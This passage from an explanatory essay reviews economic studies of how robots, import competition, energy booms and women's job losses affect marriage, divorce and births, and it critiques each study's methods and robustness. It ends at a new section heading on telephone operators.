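The first version of the paper, *Robots, Labor Markets, and Family Behavior* (2019), had larger effects on births and marriage than those in the table. *How the rise of industrial robots affects family behavior* (2019), a summary by IZA, the institute that issued that version, gives a 4% fall in marriage, 5% more divorce, 13% more cohabitation, 15% fewer marital births and 20% more nonmarital births. Overall fertility was already unchanged in that version. The revisions reduced the effect on marriage to a quarter of its original size and nearly doubled the effect on divorce, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any single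 percentage.

### Divorced people are not the same as divorces

The survey asked about recent weddings and divorces for only part of the period, so Anelli and colleagues used the share of people who were currently married or divorced. The 9% rise is therefore in the share of people who are divorced, not in the yearly number of divorces. That share would also rise if divorced people took longer to remarry, which is plausible where men's pay is falling. If new divorces account for the whole increase, their yearly number must have risen by more than 9% for some time, because the share changes slowly.

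Even so, the pattern differs from the one after Chinese imports, when fewer women had ever married and the share who were divorced, separated or widowed fell slightly. With more robots, the married share fell by 0.4 percentage points and the divorced share rose by 0.9, so the share of everyone else, most of whom have never married, must have fallen by about half a point. Taken at face value, these results suggest that imports kept people from marrying, while robots increased divorce among those who had married.

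One possible reason is that imports reduced women's employment as well as men's, while the family study's estimates link robots to higher employment among women. A wife who can support herself can more easily leave her marriage or bargain within it. But the studies also cover different periods and age groups, and no one has compared them directly to see which difference matters.

### Age, birth order and completed fertility

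The effects on marriage were concentrated among people aged 30 to 50. In this group, the married share fell by 1.3 points, the divorced share rose by 1.3, and cohabitation rose by 0.8, all statistically significant. At ages 16 to 29, the married share rose by 0.9 points, which is only marginally significant, and neither divorce nor cohabitation clearly changed.

Marital births fell mainly among women aged 30 to 50, by 0.5 percentage points from an average of 2.6%. Nonmarital births rose most among women under 30, by 0.6 percentage points from an average of 4.0%. Total births did not change significantly in either age group.

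The results depend on the age range. Marriage falls by a highly significant 1.4 points among people aged 15 to 44, but by only 0.4 points, which is insignificant, among those aged 16 to 50. Among teenagers aged 15 to 19, the estimates imply that 1.9 more robots raised the married share by 0.7 points, when the average was only 0.8%. Robots are unlikely to have nearly doubled teenage marriage. Something else may have affected young people in the exposed zones, or the yearly samples of teenagers in small zones may be too small to be reliable.

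People with children account for the decline in marriage. The share of them who were married fell by 2.1 points, while the share among people without children rose by an insignificant 0.6. Robots may have strained families that already had children. The decline could also reflect the growing number of unmarried women becoming mothers, which by itself lowers the share of parents who are married.

Anelli and colleagues also separated first births from later ones, because a shock might stop couples from starting a family or only from enlarging it. Both kinds moved in the same way. First births fell by 17% among married women and rose by 17% among unmarried women. Later births fell by 11% and rose by 14%. (One sentence in the working paper calls the 17% change for married women an increase, but the table behind it gives a decrease.)

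To find out whether the changes last, Anelli and colleagues looked at women aged 45 to 50, nearly all of whom have finished having children. With more robots, married women of that age had 3.7% fewer children and unmarried women had 21% more, while the average for all women did not change. They take this as a sign that women did not make up the lost marital births later, but they advise caution because the survey does not record past marriages or follow the same women over time.

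The results for women aged 45 to 50 in 2005–2016 are weak evidence about completed fertility. These women were born between 1955 and 1971 and turned 35 between 1990 and 2006, so most of them had their children before the increase in robots that the study measures. They average only 0.9 children in these data, less than half of what American women typically have over a lifetime, probably because the count includes only children who still live at home. Divorce also affects the results: when a mother of two divorces at 44, her children move from the married count to the unmarried one, although she has had no more births. Both differences are only marginally significant. The study also can't show whether the younger women who had fewer marital births were postponing them. *Robots Jobs and Optimal Fertility Timing* examines timing using the age at first birth.

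### Does the result depend on electronics?

Researchers use Rotemberg weights to check whether a shift-share estimate depends mainly on a few industries. An industry's weight measures how sensitive the overall estimate is to bias from other things happening in the places where that industry clusters. In the family study, electronics has an average weight of 0.32, and no other industry has more than 0.05. The car industry, which used the most robots, has 0.01.

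Electronics factories were also losing work to Asia. If that loss, rather than robots, broke up marriages in electronics towns, the estimates would overstate the effect of robots. Anelli and colleagues first removed electronics robots from the measure, and the results hardly changed. They then allowed trends to differ between zones with more electronics jobs and zones with fewer. The fall in marital births stayed at 0.4 points, and divorce and cohabitation still rose. But the rise in nonmarital births shrank from 0.3 points to 0.1 and was no longer significant, so the evidence for that rise is weaker than the evidence for the fall in marital births.

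Total births matter most here. With the electronics controls, the estimated effect is a fall of 0.1 points, which is not significant. The same comparison without the European instrument gives a significant fall of 0.5 points. Among people who still live in the state where they were born, the instrumented estimate is a significant rise of 0.6 points. These estimates show no consistent fall, but two of them differ significantly from zero.

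Altindag and colleagues used a similar measure for nearly the same years and got almost the opposite weights, with 1.295 for cars and −0.086 for electronics. (The weights in their study sum to one, but a single industry's weight can be above one or below zero.) Among other differences in method, they look at one change over twelve years and predict it from European robots installed before 2004. The two studies of "robot exposure" may therefore be comparing different towns, which could help explain why their employment estimates are so far apart.

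They calculate that their 19 industries amount to only about two independent shocks, and say that no standard method gives a fully reliable margin of error with so few. The family study treats each commuting zone as separate evidence, so its margins of error may be too narrow. This would matter most for results that are barely statistically significant.

### Earlier trends, recession and imports

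Exposed zones might have been changing before the robots came. Using the 1980 and 1990 censuses, Anelli and colleagues found that trends in marriage, divorce and marital births in the 1980s were no different in zones that later had more robots. Cohabitation and nonmarital births had been rising slightly less in those zones, the opposite of what happened afterwards. They chose the 1980s because robots were already spreading in the 1990s. Because the test covers only the 1980s, it can't rule out that these zones changed for reasons other than robots between 1990 and 2005, when many of them lost other factory work.

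The Great Recession could also bias the estimates, because it fell in the middle of the period and hit car towns especially hard, while the year effects remove only its average impact. When Anelli and colleagues let outcomes change differently over time in zones with more car jobs, marital births fell by 0.6 points and nonmarital births rose by 0.4, slightly more than in the main results. The increase in divorce shrank from 0.9 to 0.6 points and became only marginally significant.

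Chinese imports seem to matter less to the family results. In 2000 Congress granted China permanent normal trade relations, which removed the threat of much higher tariffs and exposed some industries to more competition than others. The family results stayed almost the same after controlling for each zone's exposure to that change. Industries that installed many robots were generally not the ones that moved production abroad, so the robot study's evidence is largely separate from that of the import studies.

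The study also tested whether migration affected the results, since losing young, unattached workers would raise a zone's married share even if no one married. Among people who had not moved in the previous year, marital births still fell and nonmarital births still rose. The fall in marriage was larger, at 0.9 points, but only marginally significant.

### Whether men's pay explains the shift

Anelli and colleagues conclude that robots made men less attractive as husbands. As with imports, the result doesn't show whether Becker's account or Wilson's is right. It also isn't clear that pay explains most of the change. In the same data, marriage and marital births are more common in places and years where men earn more relative to women, but the link is weak. Based on that link, a 4.2% fall in men's relative income would reduce marital births by about 0.02 points, a twentieth of the 0.4-point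 fall that the study estimates for robots.

That comparison is rough because yearly incomes in small zones are noisy, which makes any link with them look weaker than it is, and because the link is only a correlation. Still, it leaves room for other explanations. For example, a man who is still working but expects his trade to disappear may seem a risky husband even before his pay falls, and a survey of current income would not record that.

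## What happens when men's earnings rise

If men's lost earnings reduce marriage, higher earnings should increase it. Energy booms offer a test, because they suddenly raise the pay of men without degrees in places that happen to have coal, oil or gas underground. The American results conflict. In the 1970s a coal boom in Appalachia increased marriage and reduced births to unmarried women. In the 2000s a boom in fracking, which extracts oil and gas by cracking rock with high-pressure fluid, increased births to both married and unmarried women but did not increase marriage.

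### The Appalachian coal boom and bust

New regulations and the 1973–74 oil embargo made coal far more valuable. Its real price rose by 44% between 1973 and 1974 alone, and for the rest of the decade it stayed at more than twice its 1960s level. It then fell through the 1980s, and by 1990 it was back to about where it had been in 1970. Black, Kolesnikova and colleagues (2011), in *Are Children “Normal”?*, a working paper that became a 2013 article, used this rise and fall to study births in Kentucky, Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia. (Economists call a good "normal" if people want more of it when their income rises.)

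In 32 counties of these states, coal provided more than a tenth of all earnings in 1969, while many other counties had no coal. The price of coal depended on world events and its location on geology, so local families had no influence on where the boom happened. The instrument for each county's earnings was the value of its coal reserves, which changed with the price.

From 1970 to 1977, earnings per worker grew 3 percentage points a year faster in the 32 counties than in counties without coal, which adds up to roughly a quarter. From 1983 to 1989, they grew 2.8 points a year more slowly. In Pike County, Kentucky, income per head rose from 56% of the national average in 1969 to 90% in 1980, then fell to 63% by 1988 (Black, McKinnish and Sanders, 2000, *Are We Understating the Impact of Economic Conditions on Welfare Rolls?*). In 1970, 97% of coal workers in the four states were men, and two-thirds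 had not finished high school. Women's employment in the big coal counties fell during the 1970s compared with other counties, so the boom mostly raised men's pay.

### More births or earlier births

A 10% rise in a county's earnings due to coal increased births to married women by about 7%. When Black and colleagues used all changes in county earnings, the increase was only about 1%. They expected a stronger response to coal because its effects on earnings lasted longer and fell mainly on men, which did little to raise the earnings women would give up by having children.

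The boom also brought births forward. Women born in 1946 were 24 when it began, and by age 34 those in coal counties had had about 0.18 more children each than those in similar counties without coal. Among women born in 1936, who had most of their children before the boom, there was almost no difference. But in the 1990 census, the gap for women born in 1946, by then about 44, was only 0.025 children. Either women elsewhere had largely caught up, or people had moved between counties.

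Completed fertility changed a little. Women born in the 1940s had on average 0.04 more children in coal counties than in other counties. Women born in the 1950s, many of whom spent their twenties in the boom and their thirties in the bust, had 0.08 fewer. Black and colleagues put the total swing at about a tenth of a child.

### Marriage in the coal counties

The birth study's yearly analysis covers only married women's births, and the study does not estimate effects on marriage. Kearney and Wilson (2017), in *Male Earnings, Marriageable Men, and Nonmarital Fertility*, used the same coal data for 1969–1987 to study marriage and births to unmarried women as well. They estimate that a 10% rise in earnings per head increased births to married women by 7.5% and cut births to unmarried women by 25.5%. The 25.5% fall was from a low base of 12.8 births a year per 1,000 women aged 18 to 34. The two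 changes amount to about 6 more marital births and 3 fewer nonmarital ones per 1,000 women. The share of women aged 15 to 34 who had never married fell by 9.6%, or about 5 percentage points.

Welfare spending is consistent with this. Black, McKinnish and Sanders (2003) found in *Does the availability of high-wage jobs for low-skilled men affect welfare expenditures?* that spending fell during the coal boom, partly because there were fewer single-parent households, and rose when the coal and steel industries collapsed in the 1980s. Their 2000 brief estimates that a 10% rise in county earnings from coal cut spending on the main cash benefit for poor families with children by 7.3%. The same rise in earnings from steel cut it by an estimated 8.0%, though steel towns were more urban and had more Black workers than coal towns.

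### The fracking boom

Shale rock holds oil and gas that was too expensive to extract until drilling methods improved in the mid-2000s. Kearney and Wilson compared 2,044 areas of at least 100,000 people from 1997 to 2012. They predicted each area's production from whether it lay over a shale formation and how productive that formation was each year, because actual drilling might depend on local conditions. The figures here come from their 2017 working paper, and the published article, Kearney and Wilson (2018), reports the same pattern.

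For each $1,000 of predicted new production per resident, average earnings rose by 4.4% for men without degrees and 2.3% for women without degrees. The number of jobs held by these men rose by about 5%, while the number held by these women did not change. The table shows the effects on women aged 18 to 34.

| Outcome | Average | Change per $1,000 of production |
|---|---|---|
| Births per 1,000 women | 101 | +6.0 |
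| Marital births per 1,000 women | 62.3 | +3.6 |
| Nonmarital births per 1,000 women | 38.7 | +2.4 |
| Women who are married (%) | 29.3 | −1.4 (not significant) |
| Women who have never married (%) | 65.9 | +1.2 (not significant) |
| Women living with an unmarried partner (%) | 8.2 | +0.3 (not significant) |

Few places reached $1,000 of new production per resident. In the peak years, the top tenth of drilling areas averaged $500 to $600 per resident, which implies about 3 more births per 1,000 women, a rise of 3%.

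The estimates leave little room for a rise in marriage, since the margin of error for the change in the married share runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 0.3. A direct comparison of 2000 with 2011, made to give couples time to respond, also showed no rise, and the share of women who had never married went up slightly.

The birth results are less solid. When Kearney and Wilson let each area follow its own trend, the rise in marital births became much smaller and the rise in nonmarital births disappeared. They argue that such trends absorb part of the real effect, which is a recognised problem, but the rise in nonmarital births still depends on leaving the trends out.

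To compare the two booms, they also estimated the effect of a 10% rise in earnings from fracking. Marital and nonmarital births both rose by 12.4%, and the share of women who had never married rose by a statistically insignificant 1.7%, compared with a 9.6% fall in the coal boom. The two birth estimates also have the same margin of error, which looks like a copying mistake. Their direct estimates in percentage terms are 5.3% for marital births and 3.9% for nonmarital births, so the 12.4% figure for nonmarital births should probably be nearer 9%.

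### Changed norms

Kearney and Wilson suggest that social norms changed between the coal boom and the fracking boom. Unmarried mothers had 14% of births to women aged 18 to 34 in the coal data and 38% in the fracking data. In the 1970s, couples who became able to afford a child usually married first, but by the 2000s many did not think they had to.

They tested this by dividing areas according to how common nonmarital births were in 2000. Where such births were common, marital births rose by 2.3 per 1,000 women and nonmarital births by 2.5. Where they were less common, marital births rose by 3.8 and nonmarital births by 2.2. The larger rise in marital births fits the norms explanation, but nonmarital births rose by nearly the same amount in both kinds of area, and the differences are within the margin of error. A version using smaller areas (counties) supported the explanation more clearly,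 with almost no rise in nonmarital births where they had been less common. Church membership made no significant difference.

Among women aged 35 to 44, fracking increased marital births and reduced nonmarital ones, as coal had done a generation earlier. This may be because these women grew up when unmarried motherhood was rarer.

### Other explanations

Couples may have thought fracking jobs were too temporary to base a marriage on. Kearney and Wilson cite research by James Feyrer and colleagues, who found that two-thirds of the rise in wage income remained two years after new production began. The rise was fairly persistent, but the coal boom lasted about a decade.

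Men moving in for work could also distort the results, since newcomers may be less settled. Fracking increased the population of North Dakota's drilling counties by 12–25%, so Kearney and Wilson left out North Dakota and Montana. In the other states the increase was under 1%, and controlling for the ratio of women to men barely changed the results. Coal did not bring in many young women either. In 1980, young women in coal counties were slightly less likely to be newcomers than those elsewhere.

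The share of women living with an unmarried partner didn't clearly rise, even though cohabitation had become more acceptable and cost less than a wedding or a possible divorce. Couples who already lived together may have had a child without marrying, but the study can't check this because it doesn't link births to living arrangements.

The money also went to different people. Feyrer and colleagues estimate that each extra $1 million of oil and gas brought a county $80,000 in wages and $132,000 in royalties and business income. Much of the boom's income therefore did not depend on a man having a good job. That income, like women's higher pay, could have helped women have children without a husband.

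The size of the pay rise may matter most. For men without degrees in the top tenth of drilling areas, the estimates imply a rise of only 2–3%, compared with roughly 25% for workers in the coal counties. If a man earns $30,000 and he and his partner will marry only once he earns $35,000, a 25% rise takes him past that threshold, to $37,500. A 2.5% rise takes him only to $30,750, so they still don't marry. Comparing the effects of a 10% rise in both booms assumes that a small raise has a proportionally small effect, which would be wrong if couples wait for a threshold.

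### Coal and oil in the same decade

Comparing the 1970s with the 2000s makes it hard to separate changed norms from other changes over those years. In the doctoral dissertation *Essays on the Responses to Local Labor Market Shocks*, Li (2018) instead compared coal counties with oil and gas counties, mostly in the South and the Great Plains, during the booms of the 1970s and the busts of the 1980s. The table shows the effect of a 10% change in earnings per head on births. It also shows the change in the married share of women aged 20 to 34 over the decade, relative to counties without the industry.

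| Episode | Change in earnings | Marital births | Nonmarital births | Married share over the decade (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal boom | +10% | +5.0% | −14.2% | +6.4 |
| Oil boom | +10% | +7.0% | +14.1% | +1.5 |
| Coal bust | −10% | −6.3% | +6.9% | −1.5 |
| Oil bust | −10% | −8.9% | +5.1% (marginally significant) | −0.2 (not significant) |

The oil boom resembles the fracking boom, although it happened at the same time as the coal boom, so a national change in norms between the 1970s and the 2000s can't be the whole explanation. Li suggests that norms may have differed between regions, but did not measure them. WOSU's *Why Rural Coal Families Are Less Likely To Divorce* (2017) reports on research by two Ohio State professors that also found differences by place. While coal was losing jobs in the 1990s, rural coal families were less likely to divorce than metropolitan families.

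The industries also employed different workers. In 1970, 98% of coal workers were men and 1% had degrees, compared with 88% and 18% of oil and gas workers. The oil boom was also smaller relative to the local economy. Total earnings grew 6.9% a year in the coal counties during their boom and 1.6% a year in the oil counties during theirs, which may be why marriage rose less with oil. But a smaller boom can't explain why nonmarital births rose with oil and fell with coal.

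### Men's pay compared with what?

Marriage could depend on a man's pay in dollars, his pay compared with women's, or his pay compared with what people around him think a husband should earn. Fracking raised the pay of men without degrees, both in dollars and relative to women's pay, so Wilson's and Becker's theories both predict more marriage. The coal boom also raised both, and marriage did increase in that case.

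In *Marriage Meets the Joneses*, Watson and McLanahan (2011) compared men's incomes with the median income of a local reference group. Among men with the same income, those further below the median were less likely to be married, though only if their income was low. A 10% higher median was associated with 2% less marriage. The pattern also held among men who already lived with a partner, so it wasn't only a matter of finding one. They explain it by identity, arguing that couples marry when they feel they have reached the standard of living that marriage is supposed to involve.

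Suppose a man earns $30,000 where the median is $40,000. If a boom raises everyone's pay by 10%, he earns $33,000 and the median is $44,000, so he still earns 75% of the median. If only this ratio mattered, a boom that raised everyone's pay by the same percentage would not change marriage rates.

That fits fracking fairly well, because the gains spread widely. For each $1,000 of production, earnings rose 4.4% for all men without degrees and 2.9% for those who worked outside oil and gas. In the coal counties, by contrast, men's earnings grew by about 31% in mining and 6% outside it between 1970 and 1980. Men outside mining fell well behind the miners, and the same theory predicts fewer marriages for them.

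The standard might instead come from outside the county. Pike County's income rose from 56% to 90% of the national average, so its men came much closer to affording what families elsewhere in the country could. The gap was already small in the fracking areas, where men without degrees earned $42,930 in 2000, compared with $43,295 elsewhere. None of the boom studies tests this explanation.

Relative income also leaves most of the long decline in marriage unexplained. In an earlier version of their paper, Watson and McLanahan (2009) attribute to it 10–15% of the decline among low-income white men since 1970, but more than half of the lasting gap in marriage between high-income and low-income men. Because they compare men in different reference groups and do not follow a sudden change in pay, other features of high-income places, such as expensive housing, might account for some of the link.

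Equitable Growth's *Local economic decline affects marriage and fertility rates* describes research by Marianne Bertrand, Emir Kamenica and Jessica Pan, who found that marriage is less likely when a woman would probably earn more than her husband. They attribute this to ideas about gender roles rather than to gains from specialisation. If they are right, a raise would increase marriage mainly among men who go from earning less than their partner to earning more, and a small raise would do that for few men.

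### Whether marriage returns when pay does

Births rose with men's pay in all three booms, so a place that regains good jobs for men can expect to recover some of its lost births. The coal results suggest that the lasting increase in births per woman would be smaller than the initial rise in the birth rate.

Marriage did recover in Appalachia, where the boom followed decades of decline, but the oil and fracking booms suggest that a recovery isn't guaranteed. Li found that marriage and marital births fell when earnings fell in both coal and oil counties, though the estimated fall in marriage in oil counties depends on the method. Rising earnings had consistent effects only on marital births. Kearney cautiously concluded that better prospects for men will not "necessarily increase marriage rates", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Would higher male earnings drive a marriage boom?* (2023).

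The fracking result does not rule out that lost work mattered at first. Kearney and Wilson suggest that men's falling earnings may have started the decline in marriage, and that having children outside marriage then became normal enough to continue even if earnings recovered. If so, some of the effect of lost work on marriage would be permanent, and restoring jobs quickly would help more than restoring them later.

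Kearney and Wilson's study tests this idea only indirectly. Areas with fracking had nearly the same marriage and birth rates as other areas in 2000, and they did not select places where a major employer had closed. The coal counties are the closest example of a place that lost its work and got it back, but when the work returned, only about one in seven births to young women there was outside marriage.

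## What happens when women lose work

Births rose with men's earnings in the coal, oil and fracking booms. Women's earnings have a less predictable effect, because a woman who loses a good job has less money for a child but also gives up less by staying home with one. In American towns where import competition hurt industries that mostly employed women, births and marriages rose. Studies in Denmark, Germany and the wider American economy help explain when women's job losses have this effect.

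### The opportunity cost of children

Parents give up earnings to have and raise children, and most of the lost earnings are usually the mother's. Economists call these lost earnings the opportunity cost of children. If a woman's pay falls, she gives up less by having a child, which encourages births (the substitution effect). But her household is also poorer, which discourages births (the income effect).

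Suppose each child costs a family *c* a year in food, clothes and other expenses, and takes a share *t* of the mother's working time. If she could earn *f* and her partner earns *m*, each child costs *c* + *tf*. If the family spends a share *s* of everything it could earn on children, the number it has is

*n* = *s*(*m* + *f*) / (*c* + *tf*)

Let *s* be 40%, *c* be $6,000 and *t* be 30%, and cut the woman's pay from $30,000 to $20,000:

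| Partner's pay | Her pay | Cost of each child | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 | 1.87 |
| $40,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 | 2.00 |
| $10,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 | 1.07 |
| $10,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 | 1.00 |

(The fractions are averages over many such families.) The same pay cut raises births among women with well-paid partners and lowers them among women with badly paid ones. A cut to a woman's pay raises births if *tm* is greater than *c*, the direct cost of a child. *tm* is $12,000 for the better-off couple, twice the direct cost, but only $3,000 for the poorer couple. In this formula, a cut to the partner's pay always lowers births, because it makes the family poorer without making a child cheaper.

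### Demand for men's and women's work in the United States

Schaller (2016), in *Booms, Busts, and Fertility*, tested the same idea for local labour demand in general, not just trade shocks. Schaller built separate shift-share measures of local demand for men's and women's work. These measures also reflect changes in the mix of men and women and the education levels in each industry's workforce.

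Schaller found that birth rates rose when job market conditions improved for men and fell by a smaller amount when they improved for women. In the trade study, a shock to women's industries likewise raised births by less than half as much as an equal shock to men's industries lowered them. A loss of work that hits both sexes equally should therefore reduce births. Consistent with this, Schaller also found that a state's birth rate falls slightly when its unemployment rises.

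These are averages for whole places, so they can't show which women have more children after losing work, or whether the women who lost the jobs are the ones having the babies.

### Danish textile workers

Researchers can follow individual workers through Denmark's population registers. After China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, the European Union lifted its quotas on Chinese textiles in 2002 and 2005. Danish imports of the affected goods from China tripled between 2002 and 2010.

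Keller and Utar (2018), in *Globalization, Gender, and the Family*, followed about 10,000 people who had full-time jobs in Danish textile and clothing firms in 1999. Roughly half worked for firms that made a product protected by one of these quotas, and the rest worked for firms that did not. They compared how the two groups' lives changed after 2002, until 2009. The figures here come from the 2021 revision of their working paper.

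Exposed men and women both lost about 15% of their earlier pay at the firm that had employed them in 1999, mostly because they lost their jobs there. Men then made up the loss elsewhere, but women earned 6–10% less than they otherwise would have in each year from 2002 to 2007.

Family outcomes also differed between men and women. The table shows the effect of exposure, in percentage points, on people who were neither married nor living with a partner in 1999.

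| Event | Single women | Single men |
|---|---|---|
| Had a child | +10.9 | −1.9 (not significant) |
| Took parental leave | +9.4 | −2.8 (not significant) |
| Married | +9.4 | −2.6 (not significant) |

Nearly all of the women's additional births came after they had left the firm where they worked in 1999, which supports the idea that job loss caused them. Married women exposed to the shock also divorced less. In slides for an earlier version of the study, Keller and Utar estimated that exposure lowered the chance of divorce by 4.0 percentage points for married women and by 8.6 points for those aged 18 to 39, with no significant change for men.

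These effects are large, but they come from only about 1,600 single workers, fewer than half of them women. Among all textile workers aged 18 to 39, including those with partners, births did not change significantly for either sex. A year-by-year version of the analysis also gives weaker results for single people. In it, exposed women had 0.10 more births relative to men, only 1.7 times the standard error. Single men became 5.5 percentage points less likely to marry, so much of the gap in marriage between the sexes came from men marrying less. This agrees with the American evidence on men who lose factory work.

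### Why age matters

Keller and Utar attribute the difference between the sexes to the biological clock. A 40-year-old man who loses his job can retrain first and have a child later. A woman of the same age has perhaps two years left to conceive, which is too little time to do both, and some women choose the child. This adds a time limit to the opportunity-cost argument, in which a woman who has a baby now gives up the chance to rebuild her career.

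The pay results fit this explanation. The earnings gap between exposed men and women appeared only among workers who were under 40 in 1999. Older women lost about as much as older men.

The results on births at each age are less convincing. Keller and Utar emphasise women who were 37 in 1999, and so turned 40 in the year the first quotas ended. Exposure gave them about 0.20 more births relative to men of the same age. But the gap was larger, at 0.38, for those who were 27, and negative for those who were 39. Some of these peaks are probably due to chance, because a small sample is split into single years of age.

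Their data on almost all of Denmark's private-sector workers are more useful here. They estimated how the growth of Chinese imports in a woman's industry affected her chance of having a child in 2000–2009, using about 400,000 women who were aged 18 to 39 in 1999. Their instruments were Chinese imports in other rich countries and a measure of transport costs. The estimated effect per unit of import penetration is 0.050 × age − 1.458, which is zero at about age 29. By this estimate, a rise of 10 percentage points in import penetration lowered the chance of having a child over the decade by 2 percentage points for a woman aged 25 and raised it by 5 points for a woman aged 39.

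Keller and Utar stress the increase at older ages, but the decrease among younger women is just as interesting. One would expect it if women in their twenties put off having children while they looked for new careers. These results depend heavily on the assumption that the effect changes by the same amount with each year of age.

The effect also varied with the work women had done. The same 10-point rise made university-educated women 3.5 points more likely to have a child, and women in top positions 8 points more likely. Women in service occupations became 7.5 points less likely. Births among office clerks, whose work AI could now affect, did not change. Keller and Utar argue that professional women responded as they did because a new job would have required the most commitment from them. The study found no sign that the response depended on having a partner, which counts against the explanation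 in the two-family example, that such women often have well-paid partners.

### Imports and exports in Germany

Trade with Eastern Europe destroyed some German jobs and created others in the same years, so Germany allows a check that Denmark doesn't. Giuntella, Rotunno and Stella (2022), in *Globalization, Fertility, and Marital Behavior in a Lowest-Low Fertility Setting*, followed about 6,500 people aged 20 to 44 in a yearly household survey from 1991 to 2018. They measured import and export growth in the industry where each person had first worked, using the trade of eight other rich countries as instruments. The table shows the separate effects of the average rise in imports and the average rise in exports.

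| Outcome | Rise in imports | Rise in exports |
|---|---|---|
| Annual pay | −5% | +5.5% |
| Chance of being in work (points) | −4.0 | +3.3 |
| Chance of having a baby in a given year (points) | −1.6 | +1.1 (marginally significant) |
| Completed fertility | −8% | +12% |

The average chance of having a baby in a given year was 4.2%, so these changes are substantial, though they built up over 27 years. They were changes in the chance of having a first child. Neither imports nor exports significantly changed the chance that people who already had a child would have another.

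In Germany, births moved in the same direction as income, the opposite of what happened to Danish women. This is most likely because the German shocks mainly hit men. The average rise in imports cut men's pay by 6% but had no clear effect on women's. Births fell significantly among men. The fall among women was smaller and not statistically significant, although the margins of error are too wide to say that the sexes differed. The German results are therefore better evidence about men's lost work than about women's, and they agree with Schaller's.

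Marriage hardly responded. Imports lowered divorce among women, but the estimate is only marginally significant.

It isn't clear whether trade as a whole raised or lowered German births. The yearly figures imply a small net fall, while the completed-fertility figures imply a net rise. I trust the yearly figures more, because people in the completed-fertility sample average only 0.82 children, about half the European Union's completed fertility, so the survey probably missed some children.

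### Why Denmark's leave and childcare may matter

Both research teams suggest that policy helped produce the Danish result. From 2002 the state guaranteed 52 weeks of leave for each birth, paid at the rate of unemployment benefit, with 18 weeks for the mother, 2 for the father and 32 for them to share. Unemployment insurance and other transfers also made up for lost pay. Keller and Utar found that total income, including benefits, did not fall in the long run for exposed workers of either sex.

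State benefits could reverse the effect of a woman's lost pay on births. In the poorer family of the earlier example, the woman's pay cut lowered births from 1.07 to 1.00. If benefits replace the $10,000 she lost, the family's income stays at $40,000 while the cost of a child still falls to $12,000, and births rise to 1.33. The benefits remove the income effect and leave the substitution effect. An American woman who loses a factory job gets much less help, so her lost income matters more.

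Paid leave could also encourage births more directly, because a woman on unemployment benefit gives up almost nothing by going on leave at the same rate. But this can't be the main explanation, since hardly any of the additional Danish births were to women who were unemployed at the time.

The role of childcare is less clear. Giuntella and colleagues list childcare subsidies among the differences between Denmark and Germany, and in a column for CEPR, a network of European economists, they cite research showing that births in rich countries now depend heavily on whether women can combine a career with a family. Subsidised childcare makes that easier, but it also weakens the substitution effect, because a mother who can return to work soon gives up less pay. A $10,000 pay cut lowers the cost of having a child by $3,000 if the child takes 30% of her working time, but by only $1,000 if the child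 takes 10%. Good childcare may therefore explain why Danes have more children than Germans, but not why Danish women had more children after losing work.

No one has tested the policy explanation directly, and the studies also differ in what they compare. The Danish study compares workers within an industry, so an exposed woman could still meet a man whose job was safe. The American trade study compares whole towns, where the same shock also affects the men a woman might marry.

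### Women's relative pay and the choice of husband

The Danish marriage result fits Becker's idea that couples gain more from marrying when their earnings differ more. By that logic, the marriages that lower pay for women would add are ones where the financial gain outweighs a dislike of living together. In the earlier example of Becker's formula, a man who could earn $40,000 and a woman who could earn $30,000 gain $2,500 a year by marrying. If she would pay up to $2,000 a year to avoid living with him, she still marries him. If his pay falls by 10%, the gain drops to $1,500 and she stays single. A woman who enjoys the man's company marries him in both cases.

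Shenhav (2021), in *Lowering Standards to Wed*, tested this reasoning on three decades of American data. The paper measures relative pay using national changes in demand for different kinds of work. These changes favoured women because more of them worked in jobs that need thinking and social skills. Higher relative pay for women reduced marriage with no switch to cohabitation, and the women who did marry had better-educated husbands.

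In *What Women Want*, Shenhav (2015) finds that a 10% rise in women's pay relative to men's lowered the share of women who were married by 4.7 percentage points, almost entirely because fewer women married for the first time. It made women 20% more likely to be single parents but had no effect on how many children they had. The rise in relative pay accounted for about a fifth of the fall in marriage between 1980 and 2010, when the married share of women aged 22 to 44 dropped from 73% to 56%. It also left more women in poverty, especially those with little education, which Shenhav interprets as a sign that some women were willing to be poorer in order to be independent. These figures come from an early draft, and the published ones may differ.

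Read in reverse, these results suggest that if women lost pay relative to men, more would marry, and many of the additional husbands would be men they would otherwise have turned down. A rise in marriage after women lose work would therefore not mean that they were better off. But women's pay rose relative to men's in every state between 1980 and 2010, by between 5% and almost 30%, so the data include no state where it fell. Women who are used to earning their own living may respond differently to losing pay than women in the past responded to gaining it.

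A husband's education is also a rough measure of his quality as a partner. *College women are increasingly marrying men without degrees as college demographics shift* (Dolan, 2026) describes a working paper that found women with degrees have kept their marriage rates stable by more often marrying high-earning men without degrees.

### The norm that husbands should earn more

Lower pay for women could also increase marriage because couples dislike it when the wife earns more. In *Gender Identity and Relative Income Within Households*, Bertrand, Kamenica and Pan (2015) sorted American couples by the wife's share of their joint income. They found that the number of couples drops sharply just past one half, and they attribute the drop to a norm that husbands should earn more than their wives.

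They found other signs of this norm besides fewer marriages where women are likely to out-earn men. Wives who could out-earn their husbands are less likely to work, and those who work earn less than they could. Wives who earn more than their husbands also do more of the housework, and these couples are less happy and divorce more often.

This norm and Becker's formula make different predictions for some couples. If a woman earns $32,000 and her boyfriend $30,000, the couple gains $500 a year from specialising, with him doing more at home. If her pay falls to $28,000, they gain the same $500 by swapping roles. Becker's formula predicts no change in their chance of marrying, but the norm predicts that it rises.

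The main evidence for a norm against wives out-earning their husbands, a drop in the number of couples just past the point where the wife earns half of the couple's income, is now in dispute. Using Finnish records that link employees to employers, Zinovyeva and Tverdostup (2021), in *Gender Identity, Coworking Spouses, and Relative Income within Households*, traced the drop to couples who work together and whose earnings become more alike or exactly equal. A cluster of couples at exactly one half makes the number just past it look low by comparison. Zinovyeva and Tverdostup also found that the drop goes with a rise in women's relative earnings, whereas the norm should hold those earnings down.

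Their explanation concerns only the drop, so it does not undermine the results on marriage, housework and divorce. The marriage result is weak evidence for the norm on its own, however, because Becker's formula also predicts fewer marriages where women's pay is closer to men's, for couples in which the man earns more.

### The automation of telephone operators

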